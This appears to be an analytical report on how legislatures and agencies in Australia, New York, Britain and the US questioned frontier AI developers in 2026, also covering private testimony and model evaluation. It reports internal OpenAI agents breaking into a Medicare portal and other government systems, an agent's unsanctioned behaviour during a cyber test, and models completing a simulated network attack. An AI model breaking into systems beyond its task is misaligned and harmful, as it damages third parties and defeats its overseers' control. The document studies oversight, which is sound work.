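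Even a guarded witness under oath has to answer a direct question, refuse, or claim not to know, and each response goes on the record for the committee to follow up. Because OpenAI stayed away, the senators had only its statements to the press. Altman might have said very little if he had testified, since companies prepare their witnesses, a lawsuit had just begun, and a chief executive can fill most of each senator's five minutes with commitments to safety. OpenAI would probably have pointed to its published report again.

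Law-enforcement officials had stronger means of getting answers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a subpoena to OpenAI in the same week, part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving its models. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information. A coalition of 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, was also seeking information about the attack, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. OpenAI has a strong reason to answer Bonta because he can take it to court. But investigators often keep what they receive confidential, at least until they bring a case, so the public may have to wait a long time for the answers senators had hoped to hear on 30 September.

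## What happened when other legislatures questioned the developers?

OpenAI sent nobody to the Senate hearing of 30 September 2026, but over the next two weeks its executives testified before the New York City Council, an Australian parliamentary committee and a committee of the British House of Commons. Sam Altman did not attend any of the three. The Australian hearing is the closest parallel to the Senate's because it also dealt with a break-in by OpenAI's agents, though in Australia the company had to explain itself.

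### The Medicare portal

In June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, largely from government emails and text messages.

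| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, reviewing old test and training runs, records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily sweep |
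| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |

The email said that the agent, without using a password, had made the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page. The agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, so the delays were more serious than the damage. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. The news then took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office from the inbox.

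### What Kwon conceded in Sydney

When Parliament created its Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, OpenAI had known about the Medicare incident for at least eight days without telling the government. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) claimed in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* that the committee was the opposition's idea. Its 12 members came from the governing Labor Party, the Liberals and the independents, and Labor's Jo Briskey took the chair. Petitioners on the campaign site GetUp complained that the committee had 14 terms of reference but allowed only 16 working days for submissions. Submissions closed on 14 September, before the Prime Minister revealed the breach, so the written evidence is unlikely to have prepared members to ask about it.

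Australian parliamentary committees can generally order people to appear and to produce documents, but they cannot easily enforce those orders against someone who stays abroad. Altman declined to appear, and OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* treats Kwon's seniority as a sign that the company wanted to repair relations, but notes that Altman would have attracted more coverage.

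Kwon opened with an apology on 6 October, though SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) had already reported one from OpenAI a week earlier. His explanation of the delay was more useful. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it told anyone. When members asked why it had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon answered that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He accepted that the delay and the choice of contacts were both mistakes.

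He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. This was probably his most important concession, because it means Australia had been relying on the company to report its own agent. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents, and some of them may have been relying on it in the same way.

Kwon said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. As a result, the week before the hearing, it had alerted the state government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 29 days, but it also suggests that an OpenAI agent had broken into another government system more than two months after the Hugging Face attack. A faster alarm limits the harm from a break-in but does not prevent it, and a member could usefully have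 asked why containment had failed again.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified by video link that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. The committee could not check how many cases the search would have missed. Both companies said they would welcome a law requiring them to report incidents.

The public learned about the government's own delay on 23 November, when the minister responsible for Services Australia released nearly 100 pages of emails and texts after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. They showed that it took nine days to inform the Prime Minister's office and that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Kwon could not have given the committee much of this information.

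OpenAI had offered its supporting technical evidence to the agency in a private briefing. There is good reason to keep such evidence private until engineers have fixed the vulnerability, since someone else could exploit it. That reason doesn't apply to the dates, which would have helped the committee in October.

### New York asks for a number

The New York City Council heard its witnesses under oath on 5 October, in a session scheduled to include 14 panels, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Meta agreed to take part in September. Council speaker Julie Menin said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened them with subpoenas, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend, even after the city issued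 a subpoena.

Anthropic sent Logan Graham, head of the Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. The other companies sent policy staff: Morgan Dwyer from OpenAI, Alice Friend from Google and Shane Cahill from Meta. The former employees included Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, who had testified to the Senate five days earlier. Coxon said that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. He had been giving similar warnings since he resigned in September.

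Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk. Dwyer said she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because none was acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Friend made the same admission in a better way, saying that there is no sufficiently rigorous scientific basis for assigning precise probabilities to certain catastrophic risks, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026).

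Menin concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk of a cataclysm. This was a fair summary of the answers to her question, but it left out Graham's statement that Anthropic had spent four years measuring risks, including biological and cyber risks, and published estimates of how likely it thought certain threats were. The council would probably have learned more by asking how Anthropic had arrived at one of those estimates than by getting four guesses at the risk of a cataclysm.

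Dwyer did state a standard that others could hold OpenAI to, saying that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. The natural follow-up question was whether OpenAI had made that case for the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and who had reviewed it.

The council also asked the companies to promise not to release any model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outside testers the companies had not chosen. Dwyer replied that OpenAI would not release models it considered unsafe, and that it had delayed releases before. This would leave the judgement to OpenAI, whereas Menin had asked the company to be bound by the test result. When someone asked about reports that OpenAI had fired researchers for sharing information about rogue agents, Dwyer said she had not been involved and didn't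 know the reason. A subpoena threat can bring a company to a hearing, but the company may still send someone who can't answer the hardest questions.

On China, Turner told Menin that American companies had a reasonably high chance of building their own adversary, by which he meant misaligned AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and might one day be more powerful than China. If he is right, winning the race is worth much less, but his argument doesn't address how Chinese developers would respond to American limits.

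The council was considering bills to make companies disclose information about AI tools, to require third-party approval for AI systems in the city, and to give whistleblowers a share of fines. Another bill would create a city-run "kill switch". A city can set conditions for what it buys and for some of what businesses use there, and a reward might persuade a local employee to reveal something. But a switch in New York could at most cut off service there, and would not stop a training run in another state.

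### Three panels in one afternoon

Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its questioning on 22 September, three weeks before its hearing, by sending formal letters to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The letters contained ten questions on topics such as compulsory safety tests and government testers' access to models and training data, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). The committee wanted written answers before the hearing and gave the firms until 29 September to say whether they would attend, as LBC reported in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. Written answers let members spend the hearing on the questions a company has avoided.

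The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's official programme, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), lists three panels on 13 October, an hour apart. Outside experts and former laboratory staff, including Kokotajlo, appeared first, then the four companies, then government officials. Members put the first panel's evidence to the companies immediately. In 1969, by contrast, senators never made Wohlstetter and Rathjens work through each other's assumptions.

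The four companies disagreed about regulation. Anthropic's witness said rules should be mandatory, and OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said some should be, starting with incident reporting. Google DeepMind's witness preferred to talk about standards, while Meta's pointed out that Britain already had regulators for particular sectors. Liam Byrne, the Labour chair, told *Wired* that he wanted to expose these differences and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. Although he clearly wanted to make a political point, his questions still produced answers that people could compare.

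Duff Gordon also said that OpenAI had scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't refuse enough" and its alignment had not progressed enough, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He and Anthropic's witness said that their companies could halt or withdraw a model if British agencies showed them that it was dangerous. But TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that they also said a developer doesn't always control a model that another company hosts. A developer might therefore be unable to withdraw a model quickly even if it had never published the weights.

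The officials were at least as informative. Henry de Zoete runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. He acknowledged that the institute cannot block the release of a model it considers dangerous. Cat Little, the senior official at the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole system was voluntary for now. Specialists already knew this. By contrast, senators could not question any agency at the Senate hearing of 30 September or at the six Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024 that Leach studied, because no federal official testified.

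Five weeks later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its findings in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, and its footnotes cite numbered questions in the transcripts, so readers can check whether a witness supported the claim. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* highlights the finding that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. The committee recommends a new regulator, separate from AISI, with power to pause high-risk training and testing and to prohibit deployment.

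The government normally has two months to answer such a report (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026), so its answer to Byrne's committee is due around 18 January 2027. The duty to reply falls on ministers, not companies, and doesn't ensure a useful answer. When Byrne wrote to the AI minister in September about the government's approach to regulation, Narayan (2026) replied within a week but mostly repeated general aims and enclosed a newspaper article he had written.

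A session in late November shows how written advice can improve oral evidence. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read aloud from a letter AISI had sent him to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of other committees' chairs. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the institute thinks AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but "remain[s] highly uncertain". A politician summarising the letter from memory might easily have left out that caveat.

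### Who had to come, and what could follow

| | Sydney | New York | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Power to summon, weak against people abroad | Oath and subpoenas | Invitation with a deadline; formal powers that are hard to enforce |
| Developers' witnesses | OpenAI's chief strategy officer; Anthropic's head of safeguards and its special envoy; Google and Microsoft executives | One head of testing and three policy staff; SpaceXAI absent | Four policy executives |
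| Written material | Submissions that closed before the breach was public; government emails released later | An invitation to employees to send information, openly or in confidence | Ten questions in advance, a transcript, a report and a duty to reply |
| Possible remedy | National law | City law on local use, purchases and whistleblowers | National law |

Legal compulsion only partly explains who attended. It seems to have persuaded three companies to appear in New York, but not SpaceXAI. OpenAI sent its most senior witness to Sydney, even though a summons there would have been hard to enforce. OpenAI had strong reasons to stay on good terms with the Australian government, because Australia was deciding whether the hack had broken its laws and AI companies wanted it to relax its copyright rules.

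The Australian inquiry also got a quick response. Its committee wrote to the Prime Minister on 12 October, six days after Kwon testified. On 10 November the government announced that it would require frontier developers operating in Australia to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly. This speed was not routine, as the government took until April 2026 to answer a Senate committee's November 2024 report on AI (Australian Government, 2026). A break-in at Medicare probably hastened the response more than any rule about replies did.

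Both parliaments can also act more easily than Congress, because a government with a majority in the lower house can usually pass its own bills there. But the agent that entered the Medicare portal was running on an unreleased model, so a rule covering only products on sale in Australia would not have applied to it.

The committee's final report, published in late November, tries to deal with this. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, and that companies training models abroad could meet the requirement through an international network of safety institutes. The committee also wants to stop regulators from using a company's mandatory incident reports to penalise it, though they could still investigate independently. This would give companies less reason to delay reporting an incident until they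 have all the facts. None of the report's 46 recommendations is law yet, and even if they were enacted, Australia would still depend on foreign developers and institutes to examine models kept in the United States.

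## What do legislators learn behind closed doors?

OpenAI apologised for the Medicare break-in at a public hearing, but it offered its technical evidence to Australian officials in a private briefing. Companies often prefer private briefings, and many legislators accept them on the theory that people are franker in private. Researchers have worked out when this theory should hold. In December 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, answered legislators' questions in private and then, two days later, in public, which came close to a test of it.

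### Why an audience changes what people say

The political scientist David Stasavage made a formal case for privacy in *Polarization and Publicity* (2007). In the model, a representative knows something about which policy would work best. His constituents lack this information but already lean towards one policy. They aren't sure he is on their side, so they watch his behaviour for clues.

A legislator who debates in public can show loyalty to his constituents by taking the position they expect, even when his information points the other way. They then learn nothing from his speech, because he would have given it whatever he knew, and groups of voters who started with opposite opinions keep them.

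A legislator gains nothing by posing in private, so he can follow the evidence. For example, a senator who has promised to beat China on AI might learn that safer testing would delay American companies by only a few weeks. He might admit in a closed meeting, though not on television, that the delay is worth accepting. But privacy also lets a representative who secretly serves someone else pursue his own interests without being caught. Privacy therefore looks better the more voters can trust their representatives.

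In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat studied experts who want to seem competent rather than loyal. He concluded that observing the results of an expert's decisions generally helps, but observing the expert's actions can make those decisions worse.

Suppose, for example, that 20 per cent of new AI models are dangerous and that a government tester must report on each one. Half of all testers are able and always right. The other half are weak and right 70 per cent of the time, whether the model is safe or dangerous. Testers do not know which kind they are.

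| Report | Able tester, per 1,000 models | Weak tester, per 1,000 models | Chance that a tester who says this is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 200 | 380 | 34% |
| "Safe" | 800 | 620 | 56% |

Weak testers raise more alarms than strong ones because most models are safe and weak testers misjudge more of them. Reporting danger therefore makes a tester look less competent, even though such reports are right 59 per cent of the time. If the truth will take years to emerge, a tester who cares about his reputation will be tempted to call every model safe, which would make his reports worthless. If people judge him only by whether he was right, he does best by reporting what he found.

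Prat shows that watching an expert's actions can do harm even when people also see the results. Whether it does depends on how the information of able experts differs from that of weak ones. When experts conform, their decisions get worse and good experts are harder to tell from bad ones. He also finds that seeing actions and seeing results complement each other, so watching what experts do is more useful when people can also see the results.

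Applied to AI, this argument supports publishing incidents and test results while letting testers have some of their arguments in private. It supports private testimony by companies less strongly, because neither model includes a witness with a commercial interest. A chief executive who testifies in private is no longer speaking in front of rivals and investors, but is still speaking to the legislators he most wants to reassure.

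### Evidence from a central bank and an assembly

The best field evidence comes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. Until 1993 most of its members did not know that staff kept transcripts of their meetings. That autumn, under pressure from the House Banking Committee, the Fed acknowledged the transcripts and agreed to publish them after a delay of about five years.

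Ellen Meade and Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), compared the meetings before and after the change. They found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals, even though they knew nobody outside would read their words for years. Both models would predict this reluctance.

Prat himself returned to the same transcripts with Stephen Hansen and Michael McMahon. Their *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018) used software to track what members talked about, and compared newer members, who had more to prove, with experienced ones. The newer members conformed more, but also showed signs of better preparation. By their measure of how far members influenced one another, the better preparation mattered more. The main field test of the case against publicity therefore slightly favoured publicity, at least when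 publication is slow.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2018), Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes gave members of small committees private information and a reason to look competent. Openness made the committees worse at pooling what they knew, although members shared more than the theory predicted.

Delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly question ministers, much as legislators question witnesses at a hearing. For *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (2012), Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran arranged for an online newspaper to publish profiles of randomly chosen delegates, describing their performance in the assembly. On average, the profiled delegates behaved no differently from the others, but those from provinces with high internet use took less part in debate. Vietnam is a one-party state, where delegates may fear the party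 more than the voters, so American senators could easily respond to publicity by talking more.

These studies all concern people who make decisions or ask questions, so they don't show whether a company executive tells legislators more in private. That makes the two Nvidia sessions worth examining closely.

### One witness, two sessions

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Congress wanted to know how Nvidia's chips were getting there anyway, and whether they had passed through Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that denies wrongdoing. It also wanted to know whether Huang had created a security risk through a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Both sessions were about chip exports rather than the deployment of a model, so they are relevant to frontier AI mainly because they allow a comparison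 of the two formats.

The leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and of the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) questioned Huang in a transcribed interview on 1 December. The Senate Banking Committee followed on 3 December.

| | House committees, in private | Senate Banking Committee, in public |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Nearly 12 hours | More than three hours |
| Questioners | Four lawmakers | A committee of about two dozen senators |
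| Average time for each | Up to three hours | About eight minutes, if every senator took a turn |
| Oath | Yes | Yes |
| Were Nvidia's chips reaching China illegally? | "I've seen reports" | He believed so |
| Evasions | 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" | No yes or no on whether his past denials were true; could not recall when he learned that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed |
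| Documents | A White House memo about his testimony | None reported; the chair demanded that Nvidia preserve its records |
| What the public got | Prepared remarks that day, members' accounts that night, a transcript three days later | Live video and an unofficial transcript that day |

Each lawmaker in the private session had roughly twenty times as long as each senator did, but the clearest concession came in public. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Two days earlier, he had told the House lawmakers only that he had seen reports and that Nvidia's staff investigated them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

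This is the opposite of what the case for privacy suggests, but it is a poor test of that case. The private session came first, so Huang and his lawyers had two days to absorb criticism and improve his answers before the public one. He also had little reason to expect secrecy. Lawmakers announced on the evening of the interview that they planned to release a transcript, and by then they had already told reporters much of what he said.

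The extra time let lawmakers follow up on vague answers, which eight-minute turns rarely allow. When asked whether the Megaspeed executive had ever had unmonitored access to his devices, Huang said, "I do not believe so." But when lawmakers later pressed him on the circumstances, he said he believed he had once fallen asleep with her and the devices in the same room, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). The more specific question showed that his first answer wasn't safe to rely on. A committee would need to ask similar follow-up questions to find out whether a developer's staff had noticed a rogue agent before they stopped a test.

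Senators pressed Huang on subjects he would have preferred to avoid. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* recounts how Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, quoted his November 2025 statement that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. She asked whether chips had been going there at the time. He replied that Nvidia's investigations had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting them. When she asked whether his earlier statements about Megaspeed were true, he said, "I made statements that were truthful." Warren had put him in an awkward position, but she would have needed the investigation reports to get further.

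Huang also told the senators that he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, and Huang could not recall when he found out. An investigator can use those two dates to define the period in which someone at Nvidia ought to have told him more.

The House committees counted 260 non-answers, about one for every page of the 253-page transcript. The count includes every "I don't know", and some of those may have been honest answers to questions about other people's affairs. The count also doesn't show that Huang was more forgetful in private, since the committees counted only their own session.

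### What the transcript corrected

Members described the interview that night and published the transcript later, so readers can check the descriptions against it. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports the first accounts. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, said Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, though not specifically Nvidia's. According to the same article, Huang had been regularly deleting messages, including those with President Trump.

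The transcript is less definite than the first night's accounts on both points. "I've seen reports" is weaker than an acknowledgement. Huang said that he routinely deleted messages, but KPBS reports that he could not recall whether he had deleted any with the president. He may have said different things at different times in a 12-hour interview, so the discrepancy doesn't mean anyone was being misleading. But a reader who had only the early accounts would have been too confident about what he admitted.

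Teter testified privately to the House committees on 2 December. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that lawmakers said afterwards that he had contradicted Huang and left them doubtful about how rigorously Nvidia followed export law. This could be the most important thing that either committee learned that week. But the senators who questioned Huang in public the next morning, like everyone else, had to rely on what House members had told reporters. Because accounts of Huang's interview had contained errors, it would be unwise to rely on the claim that Teter contradicted him without seeing Teter's answers.

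The chairmen call the released transcript complete, but the NPR version of the KPBS article links to a copy labelled "Redacted", and a reader can't tell how important the missing passages are. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) also presents six excerpts under headings that the committee wrote. In one heading, the committee argues that Huang would still sell chips to a company involved in a genocide if doing so were legal, and that this "shows no concern for human rights". Readers have to look at the testimony itself to see what he was asked and the words he used in reply.

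A closed session also lets its organisers choose which legislators hear the evidence. The House Intelligence Committee was due to take part in an interview about Chinese espionage on 1 December. The day before, its senior Democrat, Jim Himes, said the committee's Republican chairman had excluded it. The members with the most experience of the subject were therefore absent.

Separately from both sessions, Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission on 4 December that its investigation into Huang's conduct had found "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, and that it would delay its quarterly filings. A company has to tell investors such things whether or not a legislator asks.

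### Claims that nobody outside can check

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who have both testified to Congress about technology, want the Senate to stop taking evidence on AI in private. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they criticise the nine AI Insight Forums that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held for senators in 2023. Technology executives got extraordinary access to lawmakers, while the press and public could neither watch nor assess what the executives said. The Senate never released a comprehensive record. Some participants published their written statements, but these don't show how they answered questions or whether anyone disagreed.

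After the first forum, Schumer told reporters that he had asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI and that everyone had raised a hand. Without a transcript, it is unclear what the executives thought they were agreeing to, which could have been anything from research grants to a licensing agency.

The forums led to a report that emphasised new funding. Hickok and Rotenberg think it contained little about safeguards. They also argue that secrecy helped cause several AI bills to fail, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need for them. Secrecy is unlikely to have been the main cause, because Congress also passed no general law on frontier models after Richard Blumenthal's public AI hearings of the same period, even though their first witness was famous.

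Their complaint about unassessed claims is stronger, because legislators have little ability to check technical claims themselves. McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, found that Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but were not authorised to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the safety debate. If a company tells senators in private that its agents stop when a user tells them to, the senators' staff can't test the claim, but if the company says so in public, any researcher with access to the product can test it the same day.

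The earlier numerical example gives an idea of how much franker a witness would have to be in private to make up for this. There, the company witness called 80 per cent of unsafe systems "safe", so his reassurance lowered the legislator's estimate of the danger only from 30 to 27 per cent. If he called only half of them safe in private, his reassurance would lower her estimate to 18 per cent. That is an improvement, but the independent evaluator's "safe" lowered it to 9 per cent. To be as informative as the evaluator, the company witness would have to call nearly four in five unsafe systems unsafe. The legislator would also need some way of knowing that he had become franker.

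Secrecy sometimes produces frank advice. The White House's science advisers were blunter about Safeguard in a secret letter than officials were in testimony. But they wrote the letter for the president's staff, whom they were not trying to win over, and the Senate did not see it.

### What did Hinton say would take a year?

On 16 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a pause in AI development, held a private briefing for senators on the Hugging Face attack and the dangers of AI. Curi (2026), in *Scoop: Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing*, reported from his invitation letter that the briefing was planned to last an hour. The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the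 attack.

Fourlis (2026) reports in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* that the meeting was closed and that Hinton gave a warning as he left. Much of what the public knows about the meeting comes from participants, including Hinton, who spoke to reporters afterwards.

Press reports leave even Hinton's main warning unclear. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, relying on NBC News, says that, when asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." It separately quotes his remark that many researchers now expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a few years. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* also relies on NBC but runs the two remarks together, so the year could easily be read as Hinton's forecast for the arrival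 of superintelligence.

One claim is a judgement about politics, and the other is a prediction about technology that most of Hinton's colleagues would consider extreme. A reader could quickly settle which he meant from a public recording. Without one, a senator who missed the briefing might hear either version from a colleague and have no way to check.

Knowing what Cotra said would be even more valuable. She had spent days inside OpenAI, and at the public hearing two weeks later METR's president mostly repeated what METR had already published. Outsiders can't tell whether Cotra gave the senators franker answers in private, which may have made the briefing the better session, or kept to the published assessment, which would have given them only a convenient summary.

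### How closed was the April roundtable?

A House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" on 16 April 2026 with AI executives, academics and companies that use the technology. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes the meeting, naming eight legislators and three panellists and quoting some of the exchanges between them. A reporter was therefore very probably in the room or watching a broadcast, so the meeting shouldn't be counted as a closed briefing. It shouldn't be counted as a full public hearing either, because the article doesn't mention an oath or an official transcript.

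Some remarks were unusually frank. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible safeguards. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work".

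Congress was busy that day with surveillance powers and a war with Iran, and few people paid attention to the roundtable. Stasavage argues that representatives posture for an audience, so a meeting that hardly anyone watches might give members much of the freedom of a private one while still leaving some record, though one meeting isn't enough to establish this. The roundtable also had a familiar weakness, since members raised subjects ranging from chatbots in government offices to how their districts could attract AI firms, and none got much time.

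### Partly open forms

Committees can conduct part of their scrutiny in public and part in private. Congress already splits some documents this way. The annual bill that authorises intelligence spending, for example, has a classified annex, which members can read in a secure place. The public can read the bill and knows that the annex exists.

A report on a frontier model could work the same way. The open part would cover what the evaluators tested, how often the safeguards failed and what the evaluators could not find out, while the annex would contain the working attacks. Whoever writes the report may move embarrassing material into the annex along with the dangerous material. A committee could make this harder by requiring a public line on each withheld item, with the reason for withholding it. If the report withheld a failure rate, for example, an outside expert could at least object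 that publishing it would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

A committee can also hear testimony in an open session and then a closed one under the rules for protecting national security. The witness then has to say in public which questions he can't answer there, and people can later ask committee members whether they got their answers. Starting in private instead lets questioners find out what a witness knows before they use their few public minutes on him. This worked only partly in Huang's case because the private and public questioners sat in different chambers. KPBS reported on 4 December that he was expected before the House Intelligence Committee the following week in a classified session, which would follow his private and public testimony.

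The third possibility is to question a witness in private and publish the transcript later. The right delay depends on what the committee is protecting. If it fears that witnesses will match their stories, it can wait until it has interviewed all of them. (The House leaders gave up this protection when they described Huang's answers to reporters the night before Teter testified, though Huang's own staff and lawyers had already heard them in the room.) If a transcript describes an unrepaired flaw in a computer system, the committee can wait for the repair. To make witnesses more candid, the delay would have to be much longer, and the Federal Reserve's experience suggests that even a five-year delay leaves people somewhat cautious.

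Five years is also far too long in AI, because an account of a model's weaknesses would by then be mainly of historical interest. For most technical testimony, a committee would do better to publish within weeks, even if witnesses are more guarded as a result, and to announce the publication date before the interview. Otherwise its leaders can hear the answers before deciding whether to publish them.

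## What can agency review find that a hearing cannot?

By December 2026, government testing bodies had run frontier models themselves and found things that no witness could have told a hearing. But most of these bodies can test a model only if its developer agrees, and only one has a clear legal power to keep a model off the market.

### How testers work

The testers first need the model, preferably weeks before its release. Public versions refuse many dangerous requests, which would hide what the model can do, so developers often give testers a version with safeguards reduced or removed. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this practice at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that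 were still unreleased.

The testers then set tasks, deciding in advance what counts as success, and read the steps the model took. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to test agents, gives the example of an agent booking a flight. A tester who checks only that it booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake along the way.

A model may act differently each time it gets the same task, so testers repeat the task and report how often the model succeeds. Suppose a company tests a model once on a dangerous task and the model fails. Its witness could truthfully tell a committee that the model failed the test. But the company has learned very little, because a model that succeeds one time in five would fail a single attempt 80 per cent of the time. Ten failures in a row would be better evidence, because such a model would fail all ten attempts only about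 11 per cent of the time.

### Twelve runs out of twelve

On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest simulated cyberattack, called Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months designing it with the National Cyber Security Centre. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* gives the fullest description. The test simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with automated defences but no security team on watch. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, it contained no deliberate route to the target. To succeed, a model had to produce a particular secret from the research network.

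AISI gave the models the goal but no hints. It switched off their cyber safeguards and ran the test offline. Running it offline was a sensible precaution, given that AISI has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its cyber tests.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its true success rate could still be below 100 per cent, but if it were below 78 per cent and the runs were independent, the model would have had less than a one-in-20 chance of succeeding all 12 times. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished (an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth), and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports a median cost per successful run of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

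Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts the model's median time at about 15 hours. The five hours reported in headlines was the fastest of the 12 runs.

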